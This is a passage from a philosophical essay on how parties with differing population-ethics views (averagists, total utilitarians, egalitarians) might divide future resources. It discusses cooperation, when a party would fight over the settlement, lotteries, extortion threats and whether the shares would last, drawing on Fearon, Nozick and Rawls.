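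Forethought is more hopeful about evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your choice is evidence about what many similar decision-makers elsewhere will choose. If I hold back, I should expect everyone who reasons as I do to hold back too, so I gain nothing by it. Averagists in separate civilisations could all choose *few* for this reason. But the argument only applies to people who accept it and whose decisions resemble yours. It also gives total utilitarians no reason to want a higher average, so they would all choose *many*.

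A high average isn't much of a shared good. If the 100 parties voted for a rule that everyone must choose *middling*, any impartial total utilitarians among them would count a loss of 100 billion units of welfare for each unit of land that would otherwise have gone to *many*. Forethought acknowledges that coalitions may pay for things that others dislike or think worthless, such as keeping vast regions of space as nature reserves.

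Improving life in the poorest territories is a more promising candidate. Egalitarians, prioritarians and rank-weighters all want it, and so do total utilitarians wherever resources do more good there. Suppose there are ten rich territories and one poor one, and each rich party values a unit of welfare that reaches the poor territory a fifth as much as a unit kept at home. A party that gives one unit alone loses 0.8 overall. If all ten give one, each gives up 1 and gains 2 from the ten units that arrive, for a net gain of 1. But a party that gives nothing while the other nine give gains 1.8.

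People might also prefer to pool their resources to benefit their own group. Forethought gives the case of a nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as a good that everyone shares. If a billion of the world's 10 billion people are her fellow nationals, a scheme with them is ten times better by her values than one with everybody. People in rich territories with a common religion or history could likewise tax themselves heavily for each other's benefit. If they are already the best off, this would widen the gap that egalitarians hoped the money would close.

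## When a party would gain by breaking or reopening the settlement

A party that can't pay its neighbours to change may consider forcing them. How likely it is to do so depends on which of three faults the settlement has. A settlement is inefficient if some other arrangement would suit every party better. It is resented if a party dislikes what others do with their shares but would still rather keep its own share than fight. It is unstable if some party expects to gain by breaking it.

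Inefficiency, resentment and an incentive to break a settlement can each occur without the others. With *blend* on the menu, the division between averagists and total utilitarians was inefficient, because both would have preferred *blend* everywhere. A total utilitarian in B may resent A's choice of *few*, which lowers the world's total welfare by 900 billion units, and still have no reason to go to war over it. On the original menu, there is no change of plan that both the averagists in A and the total utilitarians in B would accept, so that division is efficient, but the averagists may still gain by breaking it.

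### The chance of winning that would justify a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats war as a costly lottery. Two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 · 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c(A) and c(B), measured as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c(A) and p + c(B). This result assumes that each side likes an even split at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compares leaders who prefer the gamble to compulsive gamblers, and doubts that there have been many.

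Set the costs aside for now. Suppose a party values the settlement at S, winning everything at W and losing everything at L. It expects to gain by fighting when its chance of winning is above

(S − L) / (W − L)

If two parties have additive views and fixed plans for their land, each party's threshold equals its share. Suppose a unit of resources is worth w to a party if it holds the unit and l if its rival does. A share s of the resources is then worth s · w + (1 − s) · l, the same as a chance s of winning everything. For example, total utilitarians who share the world equally with a party that always chooses *few* have 1100 now and would have 2000 if they won and 200 if they lost, so their threshold is 50%. Tomasik makes the same point about a faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. To the paperclip faction, a guaranteed two-thirds of the universe is worth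 as much as a two-thirds chance of all of it.

The table applies the formula to other parties. Each party begins with half the resources.

| Party | Settlement | If it wins | If it loses | Fights if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averagist, with B at *many* | 14.6 | 100 | 10 | 5% |
| The same, after paying B to choose *middling* | 31.8 | 100 | 10 | 24% |
| Average egalitarian with a = 0.25, with B at *many* | 12.8 | 100 | 10 | 3% |
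| Rank-discounter with a factor of 0.98 per billion people, with B at *many* | 514 | 1033 | 481 | 6% |
| Total utilitarian, with averagists in A | 1900 | 2000 | 200 | 94% |
| Averagist with a very large background at 50 | −3950 | 100 | −8000 | 50% |

The averagist's threshold is low because half the resources bring her only a twentieth of the way from the worst result to the best. She is more willing to fight if her share is smaller. With a tenth of the resources, the average is 10.6 and her threshold is 0.7%. Tomasik describes a milder case, someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe gives that person a quarter of the value that all of it would, so their threshold is 25%. He thinks such people are rare.

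The egalitarian has an extra reason to fight, because a win by either party would put everyone at the same level and end the inequality that makes a divided world worse in the egalitarian's view.

Total utilitarians in B, by contrast, have a lot to lose. While they hold B, the averagists' best reply in A is *middling*, which is nearly as good as *many* by total utilitarian standards. If the averagists won both territories, they would choose *few* for each, and nine-tenths of the total welfare would be lost. The total utilitarians' view is additive, but their threshold isn't 50%, because their rivals' plan for A depends on who holds B.

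The averagists expect to gain by fighting if their chance of winning is above 5.1%, and the total utilitarians expect to gain if the averagists' chance is below 5.6%. So whatever the odds, at least one side would rather fight than keep the equal division. Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. At even odds, the averagists would fight unless they got a little over 99% of the resources, and total utilitarians left with the rest would certainly prefer to fight. Fearon's result guarantees a peaceful bargain, but it doesn't cover people who would rather gamble on all or nothing than take half.

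In the last row, the averagist's threshold returns to 50%, because a large background population makes her view additive in practice. But she has to be almost certain that this population exists, since even a 1% probability that it doesn't keeps her threshold close to 5%.

### Drawing lots instead

Fearon notes that when a dispute can't be settled by dividing the prize, the parties could use a random draw. Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts, and the parties to a settlement could also draw lots.

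Suppose again that B's owners count only the welfare of people in B. The best payment the averagists could make them gave a world average of 32.3 and left B's owners with the 1000 billion they already had. If the two sides instead agree to a lottery that gives the averagists a one in three chance of holding everything, both do better than under any payment. The expected average rises to 40, and the expected total for B's owners rises to 1333 billion.

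But the loser of the lottery gets nothing, which the division into shares was meant to prevent. A cautious averagist, who gives extra weight to bad results as Buchak's chooser does, might prefer her 32.3. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the agreement, so a lottery needs better enforcement than a division does.

### What a fight would cost

The thresholds assume that fighting itself causes no losses, that the defeated party ends up with nothing, and that each party does whatever has the best expected result by its own standard. Changing these assumptions affects the parties very differently.

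Total utilitarians soon lose interest in war if it destroys resources. They have 1900 now and could win at most 2000, so a war that destroyed more than 5% of the resources would leave them worse off even if they were certain to win. Averagists hardly mind such losses, because an averagist who wins a half-ruined universe can fill the remaining half with people at 100 and get the same average. Rivals therefore can't deter her by threatening to destroy the galaxies she wants to capture.

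Ruined lives would deter an averagist much more effectively. Suppose the war adds a billion people at −50 to whoever lives in the two territories afterwards. If the averagists win and choose *few* everywhere, the average is 50 instead of 100, and their threshold rises from 5% to 12%. With ten billion such people, the winners would do best to choose *middling* everywhere, for an average of 18.6, and the threshold is 65%. Ruined lives reduce the value of an averagist victory this much because averagists want a small population, in which each victim has a larger effect on the average.

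A strong defence makes conquest less likely, but it can also reduce what an attacker loses by failing. Suppose A's averagists can use half their resources for an attack and keep the other half if it fails. Failure would lower the average from 14.6 to 12.6, and success would raise it to 100, so they would attack if their chance of success was above about 2%. Total utilitarians in B would never make such an attack, since even success would leave them with 1500 billion units of welfare, down from 1900 billion.

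The temptation to fight is strongest just after the founders agree on the division. It weakens as B uses its resources, because winning B doesn't undo the lives that people have already lived there. Suppose B has used half its resources to support 50 billion people at 10, and A hasn't used any. If the averagists won now, their best option would be *middling* on the remaining land, for an average of 19.5. Their threshold would then be 49%, compared with 5% at the start. Once B has used everything, they would gain nothing by fighting.

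Averagists who expect to lose their chance have a reason to act early. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks a rising one because the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can break a bargain that both sides would otherwise prefer to war. If military strength depends on population, the averagists cause such a shift themselves by choosing *middling*, which leaves them with 30 billion people against B's 100 billion. They could match B's numbers by choosing *many*, but that would lower the world average from 14.6 to 10. If machines do the fighting, population size may not matter much.

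### Patterns and later choices

A party can become dissatisfied even if nobody breaks the settlement. Suppose both territories start with *middling*, so everyone lives at 30. Over many generations, B's people choose to have larger families, until 100 billion of them live at 10. The world average falls to 14.6. B's people haven't taken anything from A, but A's averagists now have a complaint they didn't have when they signed. Changes in one territory can also make a rank-weighter's plans in the other out of date, as when Cecil's fall from 300 to 150 in B meant that A's owners should help Ann instead of Bob.

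Nozick argued against reopening a distribution to restore a favored pattern. His example begins with whatever distribution you think is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The distribution no longer fits the pattern you chose, although everyone spent their own money as they liked. To restore it, you would have to forbid the payments or keep taking back the proceeds. Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) explains the underlying view that holdings are just because of the process that led to them, whatever pattern they form.

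A high average and equal welfare are both patterns, and births can upset them as easily as ticket sales can in Robert Nozick's argument against patterned distribution. To keep the world average at 30, some authority would have to keep regulating the size of B's families. Nozick's argument therefore helps B's owners when A's averagists ask to renegotiate. It doesn't count against dividing resources equally at the start, because a share-based settlement is a one-time assignment. According to Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Hillel Steiner pointed out that Nozick's reasoning has force only against applying a pattern continually, not against a one-time assignment of natural resources.

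The argument also depends on the interference being intolerable. Pomona College's teaching notes *PHILOSOPHY 33* question whether a society committed to a pattern must do anything as bad as banning people from paying to watch basketball. The society could tax Chamberlain's income, for example. For territories, the equivalent might be to charge B for each life below the world average. This is milder than limiting births, but many people would still find a charge on having children unacceptable. Nozick's argument is also only about what anyone may enforce, so an averagist could accept all of it and still think the world got worse when B's families grew.

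### Rawls's two peoples

Rawls considers a similar case in *The Law of Peoples*, in a passage that the Mises Review quotes. Two countries start with about the same wealth. One invests in industry and the other prefers "a more pastoral and leisurely society". Some decades later the first is twice as rich. If both societies are liberal or decent and made their decisions freely, Rawls thinks nobody should tax the first to give money to the second. He also thinks no tax is due if one country grows richer as its women have fewer children, while women in the other freely hold to values that favour large families. Richer peoples do have a duty to assist a poor society, but it ends once that society can support decent institutions of its own.

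Telic egalitarians would disagree with him. Suppose 10 billion people live in each territory, all at welfare 50, and A's people raise themselves to 100. With a = 0.25, an average egalitarian would at first have moved welfare from A to B only if B gained at least 1.67 units for each unit A lost. After A's success, she would do so if B gained at least 0.6 units for each unit A lost. So A's owners would face a growing demand because they had done well, although their success harmed nobody.

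Rawls's cases have drawn objections from opposing sides. The Mises Review asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply within a country, where one family may also work harder than another. E-International Relations' *The Difference Principle* objects that Rawls assumes the two countries start out equally rich, which leaves out the luck that matters so much in his theory of domestic justice. The founders of a settlement could meet the second objection by actually giving the parties equal shares. Rawls's reasoning would then apply better to the parties than to real countries.

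The appeal to choice applies less well to the children of B's founders. Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck, but not when they come from people's own choices. The founders of B chose *many*, but the people later born there at 10 didn't choose their founders, and the people born in A at 100 did nothing to earn their better start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* makes a related point against Rawls. Liberals object to inherited caste privilege because it rests on morally arbitrary facts, and many philosophers found it troubling that Rawls applied this reasoning so differently abroad.

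The luck egalitarian compares B's people with people in A, and that comparison is the same however B's people came to exist. She doesn't claim that the founders' choice made them worse off, so she can accept that most of them would never have existed if their founders had chosen *few* and still hold that they have a complaint.

Dividing the land again in equal shares per person would reward founders for choosing to create many people. Luck egalitarians could avoid that incentive by requiring founders to set aside a minimum amount for each person they bring into existence, and by letting people leave a territory if they can travel. These measures deal with the worst cases of being born in the wrong place, and they seem easier to defend than a new division in every generation. They don't remove the gap between lives at 10 and lives at 100, so a strict luck egalitarian will still think the gap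 unjust.

### Threats

A neighbour who learns what a party cares about can also use it against them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Even if people used only a small fraction of all resources to carry out such threats, this could cancel much of the future's value on views that count bad things more heavily than good ones.

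Anyone who holds an impartial view can be extorted in this way from any territory, because the view counts suffering wherever it happens. Averagists are also exposed to threats that involve no suffering. Suppose both territories have chosen *few*, so the average is 100. If B moves 1% of its land to *many*, it adds a billion people with good lives at 10, and the average falls to about 70. A critical-level view is separable but has the same weakness, because a neighbour can threaten to create good lives below the critical level. If enough people already live at 100, someone could even extort a rank-discounter by threatening to create a single person at 99.

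Laws against extortion would have trouble with these threats. A law can ban torture without defining the torturer's motives, but the act that averagists fear is founding a community of happy people, and total utilitarians would never agree to ban that. The law would have to distinguish B's owners who want *many* for its own sake from others who announce *many* only to be paid to stop, though both would sign the same contract. Fearon thinks rational states go to war partly because each has private information about how hard it is willing to fight and a reason to misstate it. B's owners would have the same reason to misstate their plans, and more neighbours will claim to need payment as averagists become more willing to pay for restraint.

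The usual remedy is to refuse every demand, since nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in. It works less well here because B's owners would lose little by carrying out the threat. They would give up 1% of their land and get a billion happy people, whom they might well be pleased to have. Forethought also worries that people with good values may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. It doubts that all sides would accept a legal order that reliably prevented threats, or that such an order would be stable.

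### Whether the shares would last

A division could well outlast these pressures. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture, in which case the first allocation could last indefinitely without any common authority. Owners might still trade or give away stars, but the starting shares would strongly influence the result. New weapons ended earlier periods when defenders had the advantage, such as those of castles and trench warfare, but a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything it could would have few new weapons left to discover.

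Treaties may also become much easier to enforce. In Forethought's account, two countries could train an AI system to uphold a treaty, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Each country would also need to verify that the other's military and police machines obeyed the treaty. The parties to a settlement could adopt the same scheme. But it would only bind parties that sign, and averagists who expect more from fighting than from their share have no reason to sign unless the cost of war or a payment from the others makes signing the better option.

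Fighting also need not last once it begins. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon acknowledges that lack of trust explains some wars well, such as the Second World War, in which the Allies demanded unconditional surrender largely because they didn't believe a deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But he finds it hard to explain long conflicts in general this way, because they often end in negotiated settlements.

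The threshold figures also overstate the danger because they are calculated as if each view were a complete guide to action. An averagist ranks outcomes by their average, but can still think that conquest and breaking promises are wrong. Temkin thought it would be wrong to blind the sighted even though doing so would improve the world in one respect. Similarly, an averagist in A might think the world would be much better if she ruled B, but leave B alone because she had promised to. People who would agree to divide the future are probably more likely than most to think this way.

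Distance weakens several of these safeguards. Tomasik asks how anyone could verify what happens in remote galaxies, since the owners could destroy the inspectors and deny it. He suggests putting members of every faction in each galaxy to check on each other, but the parties would then have to live together, which the division into territories was meant to make unnecessary. He also notes that even if every party prefers its share to fighting alone, a group of them may do better by breaking away together. Averagists, egalitarians and many rank-weighters would all like a neighbour at *many* to choose *middling*, so they are natural allies.

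A party might also start with only a brief advantage and extend it. Forethought describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. One party could take over the whole settlement this way. The parties could also use the method together, with a decade-long treaty giving them time to build one that lasts a century.

Values may change too. *Stratified Utopia* warns that agreements made today might not bind people in the far future, who may want land that their ancestors gave away. A's descendants could stop being averagists, which would end the quarrel with B, or B's could become averagists and start objecting to a third territory. Forethought thinks people may eventually be able to choose their successors' values precisely. If both territories used this ability to preserve the values they held when they signed, A's averagists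 would go on wanting B to change.
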